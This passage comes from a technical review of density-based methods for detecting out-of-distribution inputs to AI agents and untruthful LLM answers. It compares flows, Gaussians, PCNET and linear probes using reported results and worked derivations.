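Several components are necessary because the training distances form clusters. The weights πⱼ sum to one, and the method chooses the number of components, m, with a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises extra components. GEM accepts a new input if its distance d lies within three standard deviations of any component's centre. Otherwise, the agent stops and alerts the user.

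In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on Android tasks. They used held-out tasks from the same dataset as normal inputs and eight other datasets as out-of-distribution inputs. GEM classified every input correctly on five of the eight, and on average it was 23.7 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative.

GEM is worse at detecting unfamiliar desktop inputs than its overall accuracy suggests. Accuracy was 89.5 percent on one desktop dataset and 96.9 percent on the other, but normal phone tasks made up most of the inputs in both tests. Together with the reported precision and recall, these figures imply that GEM accepted about 44 and 46 percent of the unfamiliar desktop inputs. Its perfect scores on other datasets may also overstate its ability to detect unfamiliar tasks, because datasets can differ in screen size or screenshot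 style as well as in their tasks. A detector could score well by recognising the source of a screenshot, even if it couldn't distinguish tasks the agent can do from those it can't.

GEM worked poorly with four of nine models. Two were versions of OS-Atlas that had already been trained on most of the phone datasets, so those inputs were not really new to them. The other two were LLaVA-1.5 and a combination of BLIP and BERT, which Wu and colleagues say represent images too coarsely. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on phones was 28.8 percent, about what a detector would get by accepting every input.

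GEM also ignores direction, so it will accept an embedding that lies at a typical distance from the mean but in a direction with no training data. A flow on the whole vector could in principle reject such an embedding.

The last layer is not always the best choice for a detector. When a simple distance score was applied to each of the agent's 28 layers, the ninth layer worked best for four of the eight datasets. On tasks from the training domain, the agent also succeeded more often when the embeddings lay far from the mean. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model confuses such inputs with others less easily.

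GEM added 0.05 seconds to a test time of 0.77 seconds. When the agent passed flagged inputs to GPT-4o, a stronger model, the share of correct actions on a mixed test set rose from 49.4 to 58.8 percent. That gain depends on the stronger model as well as the detector.

### What a flow could gain over a Gaussian

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) compares density models on data that form two separate crescents. RealNVP, a normalizing flow, follows the curves better than a single Gaussian but tends to connect the two crescents. If hidden states for code, poetry and medical questions form separate clusters, a flow could still give a lower density to most of the space between them. A mixture of Gaussians could also separate the clusters, but it would need many components to follow a curved cluster.

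A flow may also have an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance when hidden states have heavy tails. Suppose two coordinates both have variance 1, but one follows a Gaussian distribution and the other a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. A deviation of at least five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million samples of the Gaussian coordinate and once in 1,200 samples of the Laplace coordinate. The Mahalanobis distance gives equal deviations in the two coordinates the same score. A flow with spline layers can learn the difference within the range its splines cover, and a base distribution with heavier tails could help beyond that range.

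Averaging hidden states over many tokens may reduce these gains because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many weakly dependent values tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Averaging would preserve clusters caused by topic or language, since all the tokens in a text share these, but it would reduce skew and heavy tails within each cluster. A flow is therefore more likely to outperform a Gaussian on single-token states than on the averages that Ren and colleagues used.

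### What a flow costs

Fitting a Gaussian takes one pass over the data and one matrix factorisation. Matejek and colleagues trained each flow for 512 passes. Ju and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps of 2,048 examples, or about 1,600 passes over 500,000 image-caption pairs. Flows can also have more parameters. For the 256-unit layer that Matejek and colleagues used, a flow of their design has about 1.3 million, compared with about 33,000 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

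A flow may still need less data than expected for its size. When Ju and colleagues cut the reference set from a million pairs to 50,000, accuracy on the most familiar tenth of ImageNet images fell only from 0.738 to 0.733. But their embeddings had 512 dimensions, and a flow for hidden states with 4096 dimensions may need more data.

Scoring takes little computation if it requires only one vector per input. Ju and colleagues needed five solver steps, which by their count added 6 percent to the encoder's computation. One step gave noticeably worse results, and eight were no better than five. In *SAFE-NID*, the safeguard took 23 to 60 microseconds per packet, compared with 144 to 2,418 for the classifiers.

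Scoring every token of a language model's output would take more computation. A flow on 4096-dimensional hidden states with 20 coupling layers, each using a network with two hidden layers of 4096 units, would need about 840 million multiplications per token, compared with about 8.4 million for the Mahalanobis distance. A language model with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, so the flow would add about a tenth to the computation for generation and the Mahalanobis distance about a thousandth.

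The missing comparison between flows and Gaussians on language-model hidden states would not take much work to run. *Text-ADBench* (2025) already provides a framework for testing combinations of embedding models (including Llama 3), token-pooling methods and anomaly detectors. Adding a flow and a full-covariance Gaussian to the same test would show whether the flow's extra flexibility helps on text. A fair test should include near-OOD text, because the plain Mahalanobis distance already separates news from dialogue almost perfectly.

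## Scoring untruthful generations by density

No published study appears to have tested a flow's log-likelihood for hidden states on a truthfulness benchmark. Wang and colleagues used a flow on TruthfulQA to correct hidden states rather than score them. The closest evidence comes from two detectors that use other density models, one built from Gaussians and one from a probabilistic circuit. Both also learn from labelled answers, so it is hard to tell how much the density contributes to detection.

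### Three ways to train the density

Let h⁺ be the hidden state of a truthful answer and h⁻ that of an untruthful one. The table shows three ways to train a detector on these states. p_T and p_F are the densities fitted to truthful and untruthful states, q is a single density trained on both, and α and γ are constants.

| Design | Training loss | Score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful only | E[−log p_T(h⁺)] | −log p_T(h) | True answers |
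| Two densities | E[−log p_T(h⁺)] + E[−log p_F(h⁻)] | log p_F(h) − log p_T(h) | True and false answers |
| Contrastive | α E[−log q(h⁺)] + (1 − α) E[max(0, γ + log q(h⁻) − log q(h⁺))] | −log q(h) | True and false answers |

The truthful-only design trains the flow on truthful answers by ordinary maximum likelihood. Its score measures how unusual an answer is, but not whether it is unusual in the way false answers are.

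The two-density design does measure this. If a share π of all answers is false, Bayes' rule gives

P(false | h) = π p_F(h) / (π p_F(h) + (1 − π) p_T(h))

This probability rises with the ratio p_F/p_T, so no other score could rank answers better if both densities were estimated perfectly. In the earlier example of a three-standard-deviation shift along one direction, the ratio would achieve an AUROC of 0.98, the same as the linear probe.

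Unlabelled answers can in principle replace the labelled false ones. If p_mix is the density of all answers, true and false together, then

p_mix(h) / p_T(h) = (1 − π) + π p_F(h) / p_T(h)

The left side ranks hidden states in the same order as p_F/p_T if the checked true answers are typical of the true answers in the mixture. But when errors are rare, the left side changes little as p_F/p_T changes. With π = 0.1, it is 0.9 for a state that never accompanies a false answer and 1.0 for a state that is equally dense among true and false ones. To tell these apart, the fitted log-densities must be accurate to about 0.1 nats.

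Park and colleagues use a simple version of the two-density score. They add a trained vector to the hidden states and learn a prototype direction for each class, μ_T and μ_F. The truthfulness score of a hidden state r is

exp(κ μ_T · r) / (exp(κ μ_T · r) + exp(κ μ_F · r))

where κ sets how tightly the classes cluster. For vectors of length one, this is the Bayes probability for two equally common clusters of the same width on a sphere. Its log-odds are κ(μ_T − μ_F) · r, which is linear in r, so the density ratio reduces to a linear probe on the altered states.

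The contrastive design adds a penalty unless the truthful state's log-density exceeds the untruthful state's by at least γ. With γ = 5, log-densities of −10 and −12 incur a penalty of 3, while −10 and −16 incur none. This changes what the model learns. As long as every pair violates the margin, the loss equals a constant plus

−E[log q(h⁺)] + (1 − α) E[log q(h⁻)]

which pulls q towards a shape proportional to p_T − (1 − α) p_F. With α = 0.8, a region where both kinds of state are equally dense loses a fifth of its density before rescaling. Where untruthful states are more than five times as dense as truthful ones, the loss keeps falling as q shrinks, until the pairs satisfy the margin. The score is therefore partly the output of a classifier, and the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same labels.

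### Which answers count as normal

In image classification, the reference set is usually the classifier's own training data, but a language model's training data are usually unavailable. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may perform badly on parts of its training data, so even full access would not yield a set of good answers.

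They use the model's own responses instead and keep those that pass an automatic check. On five question-answering datasets, a response must match the reference answer exactly. On the others, it must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement between two texts. Without this filter, performance on TruthfulQA and the medical dataset MedQUAD fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AlignScore cut-off mattered little on most datasets, but 0.3 was clearly best on MedQUAD because 0.1 let in wrong answers and 0.8 excluded some correct ones.

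Each way of choosing normal answers has its own bias. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the reference set favours one style of phrasing. A model's correct answers come mostly from easy questions, which could make a correct answer to a hard question look abnormal. If people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, a density model could tell them apart by recognising the author.

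### Token-level Mahalanobis scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues score a response in four steps:

1. Run the language model on the training prompts and keep every token of the responses that pass the quality check.
2. At each layer l, compute the mean μ_l and covariance Σ_l of the kept tokens' hidden states.
3. For each token of a new response, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer.
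4. Average the distances over the T tokens of the response, separately for each layer:

U_l = (1/T) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (hᵢ − μ_l)

A second version uses the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts each token's distance from a background Gaussian.

Averaging the distances gives a different result from averaging the hidden states first. If h̄ is the mean hidden state of the response and S is the covariance of its tokens around that mean, then

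U_l = (h̄ − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (h̄ − μ_l) + tr(Σ_l⁻¹ S)

Averaging the states before scoring discards the last term, which measures how widely the token states spread. Suppose hidden states are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a response has two tokens whose states are −3 and 3. The token-level score is 9, but the distance of the averaged state is 0.

This procedure produces one score per layer, 32 in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. To combine them, the team trains a linear regression:

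1. Split the training prompts into two parts and fit the Gaussians on one of them.
2. Compute the layer scores for responses in the other part, and compress them to ten numbers with PCA.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of each response's quality from these ten numbers.
4. Refit the Gaussians on all the training prompts.

The regression can include the probability that the model gave to the whole response as an eleventh number.

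The regression can also give some layers a negative weight, so that a larger distance there counts as evidence of a good answer, whereas without the regression a larger distance always counts as evidence of an error. A successful regression therefore shows that the distances contain information about quality, but not that false answers lie in regions of low density.

### Results with and without the regression

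The main experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. The metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly average quality rises as a system discards the answers it rates most uncertain. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

Without the regression, Gaussians fitted to averaged hidden states mostly scored close to zero or below. They were informative only on GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems, but did not beat the probability of the response there. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarise, where all the density methods scored about the same. Middle layers usually gave the best results, but the best layer varied, and finding it requires graded answers. The regression often matched or beat the best single layer.

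The next table gives results with the regression for Llama 3.1 8B. CoQA and SciQ test reading comprehension, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. SAPLMA is a small neural network that learns to predict truthfulness from hidden states.

| Score | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
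| Response probability | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.171 | 0.416 | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| SAPLMA | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Distances | 0.230 | 0.310 | 0.385 | 0.293 | 0.587 | 0.623 |
| Relative distances | 0.251 | 0.324 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Relative distances and response probability | 0.353 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

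Even with the regression, the relative distances beat the response's probability only on GSM8k and MMLU, and they were far worse on TriviaQA. Combining the distances with the probability helped on four of the six datasets, especially MMLU, so the distances contain information that the probability lacks.

Much of this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. When the team trained the regression on other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 for probability alone. A more cautious way of combining the two scores barely improved on probability alone, at 0.283, but did much better on MMLU, at 0.770.

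The method also helped check individual claims in long answers by Mistral 7B. The relative distances alone had an AUROC of 0.647, the best method based on token probabilities had 0.716, and a combination of the two had 0.750.

On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples gave nearly the same results as several thousand. The full method added 5 to 8 percent to the running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added 315 to 700 percent. Flows would lose much of this advantage if they replaced the Gaussian at every layer. Each flow needs about 840 million multiplications per token by the earlier estimate, so 32 flows would need about 27 billion, over three times as many as the language model itself. A practical version would have to use only a few layers or compress the states first.

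### PCNET

PCNET, the detector by Nielsen and colleagues, follows the contrastive design. A small neural network compresses the last token's hidden state at the last layer into a code of 128 numbers. A probabilistic circuit then scores this code.

Each of the 128 numbers has its own leaf at the bottom of the circuit. Each leaf mixes a Gaussian, a Laplace and a Student-t density, which share a centre and a scale. The Laplace and Student-t have heavier tails, so they accommodate extreme values better. The products and weighted averages described earlier sit above the leaves and allow the circuit to represent several clusters. The circuit has only about a thousand nodes.

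The team trained the compression network and the circuit together, with α = 0.8 and γ = 5, and left the language model unchanged. Each run made 50 passes over 250 factual and 250 hallucinated hidden states. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three random seeds. HaloScope, Du and colleagues' method for learning from unlabelled answers, was usually the strongest competing method. SQuAD v2.0 is a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions.

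| Language model | Detector | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | PCNET | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HaloScope | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | PCNET | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | HaloScope | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | PCNET | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | HaloScope | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
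| Llama-3.1-8B | PCNET | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaloScope | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

PCNET had the highest AUROC in every case, but its advantage could come from training on the factual and hallucinated labels rather than from the density. None of the four baselines trained directly on those labels. A control for this would keep the compression network, replace the circuit with an ordinary classification output and train on the same 500 examples, but the comparison did not include one.

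The true and false test answers may also have been easy to tell apart. With only 100 training examples, PCNET already reached 0.99 on CoQA with Llama-3.2-1B. In one of the paper's examples from TriviaQA, the false answer to "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS". The experiment also probably fed the same stored answers to all four language models. AutoFact, a competing method that scores the text without using hidden states, had almost identical AUROCs for every model: 0.56 on CoQA, 0.58 on SQuAD v2.0, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.34 or 0.35 on TruthfulQA. Such similar results would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers.

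*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets and found that detection on stored answers can be a poor guide to detection on new ones. Four of the datasets put a correct and a false answer into the prompt. A simple comparison of word frequencies, with no access to the language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On HaluBench, where models had answered freely, only two detectors reliably beat chance, at about 0.91. Both were classifiers trained on labelled hidden states, while HaloScope was near chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This may be partly because the sample had only 500 answers, since the linear probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, trained on 15,090, did far better on that dataset. *PARALLAX* did not test PCNET, so PCNET's performance on freely generated answers is unknown.

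Nielsen and colleagues also used PCNET to correct answers during generation. When the score crosses a threshold, their method favours those of the eight most probable next tokens that lead to a hidden state with a better score. With Llama-3.2-1B, it intervened on 78 percent of prompts on average, although only half of the test answers were false. It must therefore have intervened on at least 56 percent of the correct answers, which is a high rate of false alarms for a detector with such good AUROCs.

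### How exact is PCNET's likelihood?

Nielsen and colleagues describe PCNET's score as an exact negative log-likelihood. A standard probabilistic circuit computes an exact density, but PCNET's score differs from such a density in three ways.

The density describes the 128-number code, not the hidden state. Many hidden states can share a code, so no log-determinant connects the two densities. The compression network also learns from labels to keep the differences that separate factual from hallucinated states. A low score therefore means that a state's code resembles those of the factual training examples, but the original state could still be very unusual.

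The score is also not the logarithm of a true density. The paper calls the circuit's output an "unnormalized joint log-probability". One cause is a learned gate in each leaf, which multiplies the leaf's log-density by a number a between 0 and 1. This raises the density to the power a, so it no longer integrates to one. For a standard Gaussian with a = 0.5, the integral is 2.24. A product of 128 such leaves would integrate to about e¹⁰³.

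A constant factor like this affects training, though not the ranking once training is over. The mean log-density of a standard Gaussian coordinate is −1.419. With the gate, it becomes −1.419a, so the model can improve its apparent likelihood just by closing the gate and ignoring the coordinate. Maximising this apparent likelihood is no longer equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data.

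Training the compression network and circuit together also allows the encoder collapse described earlier. The contrastive penalty does not prevent this collapse, because shrinking all the codes can raise the log-densities of factual and hallucinated states by the same amount.

In the paper's illustration, a hallucinated state from Qwen3-4B has a negative log-likelihood of 7.41, which falls to −2.31 after correction. Under a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions, the lowest possible score is about 118. The much lower scores are consistent with codes far narrower than standard Gaussian samples, gates that have removed most of the leaves' contributions, or both.

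None of this stops PCNET from being a good detector, but its results are evidence about a trained classifier with a density-like output.

### Why two good flows can give a poor ratio

A flow on truthful states and another on untruthful ones would avoid these problems, since both likelihoods would be exact for their models. Their ratio could still be poor. If e_T(h) and e_F(h) are the errors in the two fitted log-densities, the estimated log-ratio is

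log p_F(h) − log p_T(h) = true log-ratio + e_F(h) − e_T(h)

The flows are trained separately, so their errors don't necessarily cancel in the ratio. Each flow also uses most of its capacity to model structure that true and false answers share, such as grammar and topic, and this shared structure contributes nothing to the ratio.

In the example of a three-standard-deviation shift, the true log-ratio averages −4.5 for truthful states and 4.5 for untruthful ones, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. If each flow adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.80. With a standard deviation of 10 nats, it falls to 0.67. Yet 10 nats is less than 0.2 percent of a typical log-density in 4096 dimensions, so both flows could still look excellent by their average likelihood.

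Particle physicists have run into the same problem with far more data and only five dimensions. In *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) simulated a rare signal among background events and estimated its strength from density ratios. They knew the exact densities, so they could check the estimate. With separately trained flows for signal and background, it was near 3, but the true value was 1. Each density came from an ensemble of four flows trained on five million events per class, the same data used to train the classifiers they were compared with. The task was unusually demanding because background events outnumbered signal events by about 250 to 1. A detector that only has to rank answers can tolerate larger errors.

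Their remedy is to learn ratios with a classifier. Given equal numbers of samples from densities p and q, the ideal classifier assigns a sample from either source the probability

c(h) = p(h) / (p(h) + q(h))

of having come from p, so c/(1 − c) equals p/q. Features common to both distributions largely cancel, and the classifier doesn't have to be invertible. In their hybrid method, q is a flow and the classifier learns to separate real events from the flow's samples. Multiplying the learned ratio by q gives a corrected density. For hidden states, one could fit the flow to a large unlabelled collection of answers and train the classifier on checked true answers against the flow's samples, which would require no labelled falsehoods. But if the flow fits so badly that its samples are easy to recognise, the ratios become extreme and unreliable.

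With labels for both true and false answers, a classifier can also estimate p_F/p_T directly. A linear probe trained with logistic regression already does this, assuming the log-ratio is linear in the hidden state. Training two flows is worthwhile only if the actual log-ratio is strongly nonlinear and there are enough labels to learn its shape.

Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, keep the flow but compute the ratio in one step. They train a single continuous flow that takes the class as an extra input, which gives a velocity field u_F for one class and u_T for the other. Both classes start from the same Gaussian, where the log-ratio is zero. Along a path that follows u_F from the Gaussian to the data, the log-ratio changes at the rate

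d/dt log(p_F/p_T) = tr(∂(u_T − u_F)/∂x) + (u_T − u_F) · ∇ log p_T

where the densities are those at time t, and a second network estimates the gradient of log p_T. Only the difference between the velocities appears, so wherever the two classes move alike, the contribution is zero. Computing each likelihood separately would instead require two long integrals, each with its own numerical error.

On Gaussian data with 2 to 30 dimensions, this method was faster and more accurate than subtracting two separate log-likelihoods. Another test estimated an average log-ratio from 100,000 samples per distribution. A version of the method with added noise had a mean error of 0.09 in 40 dimensions and 0.07 in 80, compared with 9.99 and 19.51 for a simple classifier.

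The classifier's failure here is compatible with the physics result. Antipov and colleagues explain that the classifier's estimates saturate in high dimensions, so it misjudges the size of the ratio. In the physics example, the reference distribution was chosen to overlap with both classes, which makes the ratios easier to learn. A detector mainly needs to rank answers correctly, and a saturated classifier may still do that. Neither experiment comes close to the conditions of hallucination detection, which involves thousands of dimensions and often only hundreds of labelled answers.

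Another way to make the errors cancel is to use one flow with two base distributions. *ResAD++* (2025) does this for image features, with one base for normal features and another for abnormal ones. Both densities contain the same log-determinant, so it drops out of the ratio, which depends only on where the flow maps the input. Besides maximising the likelihood of both classes, the method trains the score

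p_abnormal(h) / (p_normal(h) + p_abnormal(h))

with an ordinary classification loss, which directly penalises errors in the ratio. Applied to hidden states, such a flow would be a classifier that also provides two densities. That could help with an answer unlike any in the training data. A linear probe might confidently call it true or false, while the flow could give it a low density under both classes.

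## Why an atypical answer need not be false

A flow measures how unusual a hidden state is, so it can detect errors only to the extent that false answers have more unusual hidden states than true ones. If the association is modest, the flow will be a weak detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are atypical, and 30 percent of these are false, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Flagging every atypical answer would catch 30 of the 120 false answers (25 percent) and wrongly flag 70 of the 880 true ones (8 percent). The AUROC of a yes-or-no score like this is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers left unflagged, here (0.25 + 0.92)/2, or 0.59.

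### Typical falsehoods and atypical truths

"People use only ten percent of their brains" is false, but it is a familiar claim in ordinary words, so a density model probably won't assign a low density to its hidden state. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that tend to elicit such answers, and in the experiments of Nielsen and colleagues, token probability performed close to guessing on it.

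One detector tested by Hussain and Kantarcioglu uses the variation in hidden states across ten sampled answers. It did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.27. They attribute this to models repeating popular myths confidently, so that the states barely vary. That is consistent with how familiar falsehoods behave, but the detector passes these variances to a trained classifier, which should have learned from the labels that false answers vary less, so the explanation needs a separate test.

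Other evidence suggests that plausibility and truth are distinct in hidden states. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the one separating true statements from false ones. The paper also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth.

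A true answer can be atypical because its subject is rare, as in "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud", or because its style is unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, inverted word order or a translation into French or Spanish. These changes kept the meaning but raised perplexity. On simple statements in their original wording, truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar, even when the team trained new probes on the rewritten statements. It also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Unusual wording can therefore both make a true answer look atypical and make it harder for a probe to distinguish from a false one.

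An answer's length can shift its hidden states whether the answer is true or false. Suppose a flow models the average hidden state of 100-token answers, and any two tokens in an answer have a correlation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The variance of an average over T tokens is (1 + 0.1(T − 1))/T times that of one token, which is 0.109 for 100 tokens and 0.118 for 50. After whitening in 4096 dimensions, 100-token answers have a mean squared norm of 4096 with a standard deviation of about 90. For 50-token answers, the mean is 4096 × 0.118/0.109, or about 4,434. A true answer of half the usual length would therefore typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for 100-token answers.

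Length sometimes predicts errors. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering, but only 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for text written from structured data. A flow that responded to length could therefore seem to detect errors in question answering but fail on the other two tasks.

A change of topic can have a larger effect. If it moves all whitened states by 20 standard deviations along a direction unrelated to truth, it adds 400 to their expected squared norm. A threshold with a 5 percent false-positive rate on the old topic would then flag about 99 percent of true answers on the new one.

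### How one direction disappears among 4096

The earlier example of a three-standard-deviation shift showed that a density may barely reflect a consistent difference between true and false answers. A larger shift shows why. Suppose true answers follow a standard Gaussian in 4096 dimensions, false answers follow the same Gaussian with its mean moved by five standard deviations along one direction, and the flow has learned the density of true answers perfectly.

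A linear classifier that knows the direction uses only the coordinate along it. That coordinate has mean 0 for true answers and 5 for false ones, with variance 1 in both groups. Subtracting a random true answer's score from a random false answer's gives a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

Φ(5/√2) = Φ(3.54) ≈ 0.9998

The flow ranks answers by their squared norm, which averages 4,096 for true answers. Each of the 4,096 squared coordinates has variance 2, so the sum has variance 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90.

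For false answers, one term changes from z² to (5 + z)² = 25 + 10z + z². This raises the mean by 25 and the variance by 100. The difference between a random false score and a random true one then has mean 25 and variance 8,292 + 8,192 = 16,484, which is a standard deviation of 128.4. A sum of this many terms is close to Gaussian, so the AUROC is

Φ(25/128.4) = Φ(0.195) ≈ 0.58

For a shift of δ in d dimensions, the same steps give Φ(δ/√2) for the classifier and about Φ(δ²/√(4d + 4δ²)) for the density.

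| Shift in standard deviations | Linear classifier | Density, 4096 dimensions | Density, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.503 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.577 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

To reach an AUROC of 0.9 in 4096 dimensions, the classifier needs a shift of 1.8 standard deviations and the density needs 12.9. A more flexible flow would not close the gap, because the density in this example is already exact. The density does worse because it scores the size of a deviation and ignores its direction. PCNET and the regression on token-level Mahalanobis distances recover some of that information from labelled answers.

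### How true and false hidden states differ

The example would matter little if false answers differed from true ones in some other way. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that a single shift in the mean explains most of what a classifier can use. They ran pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets through three base models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, and recorded the last token's hidden state. The models did not generate the answers. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

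| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between the two means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Regularised logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |
| Classifier after removal of the mean difference | 0.499 |

Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. It scores a state by its projection onto Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. This gives less weight to directions that vary for unrelated reasons. Shrinkage stabilises the estimate of Σ by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. With shrinkage, the method closes about 73 percent of the gap between the plain projection and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance,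 rather than a complicated boundary between true and false. The plain projection and logistic regression are both linear classifiers, and the neural network's AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in every combination.

The fall to chance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team used logistic regression in this decomposition, and removing the difference between the class means almost guarantees that result. At zero weights, the gradient of the loss is proportional to that difference, so without it zero weights are already optimal, even if the two groups have very different shapes. The neural network's failure to improve on logistic regression is stronger evidence that other structure is absent.

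These results are discouraging for a flow fitted only to true answers. If true and false answers were both Gaussian with the same covariance, a best linear AUROC of 0.952 would imply that their means lie 2.35 standard deviations apart after whitening. A perfect density model of true answers would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.52 in 4096 dimensions. Keeping only the 100 directions of greatest variance helps a little. A linear classifier on those directions averaged 0.929 in the study, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a density AUROC of about 0.58.

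Whitening also made the linear classifier much worse, probably because it amplifies noise in directions along which the hidden states barely vary. A whitening flow applies the same kind of rescaling.

The two groups could still differ in overall spread. Lee and colleagues report that the 20 largest variances in the two groups have correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but a correlation does not change if every variance in one group is 10 percent larger. A density model would easily detect such a uniform difference. The neural network might have detected it too, so its result is some evidence against a large difference. Comparing the two groups' average squared Mahalanobis distances would test this more directly.

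### Answers the model writes itself

The paired design also doesn't test answers that a model writes itself. A pilot by Lee and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that the result does not carry over directly to these answers. The best classifier for paired TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the mean-shift direction from the pairs had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 answers that the model had generated. The shift between true and false generated answers was almost perpendicular to the paired one (cosine −0.095), so generated answers may still have a mean shift, but in a different direction.

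Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, studied answers generated by three models with two to three billion parameters. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to decide whether the word matched the answer's correctness. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so the probes could not infer the label from the answer's length or style alone.

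On TriviaQA, a small neural network had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for linear discriminant analysis. Poor covariance estimates do not explain this gap, because there were at least 643,000 training examples per model and shrinkage changed the linear AUROCs by at most 0.010.

The labelling scheme may explain why a neural network succeeds where a linear classifier fails. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the mismatched ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean zero, so no linear classifier can separate them, even though correctness is encoded linearly in the first coordinate. A neural network can separate them by combining the two coordinates. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this, so their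 results do not establish that correctness is encoded nonlinearly.

### Linear probes on new data

Linear probes also have a serious weakness, because a direction learned on one dataset often fails on another. In the paired study, the mean-shift directions of different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average 0.013, so the datasets' directions are only slightly related. The directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of 0.85. Lee and colleagues infer that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, though formatting differences between datasets could also contribute.

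*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also report nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks. The 2025 paper counts any cosine below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, a generous definition that includes angles just over 60 degrees.

An ordinary cosine can also exaggerate the difference between two probes. Suppose their weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), giving a cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01, the second barely affects either score, so the two probes rank the data almost identically. Weighting the cosine by the data's covariance gives 0.998. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that this weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent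 for the ordinary cosine.

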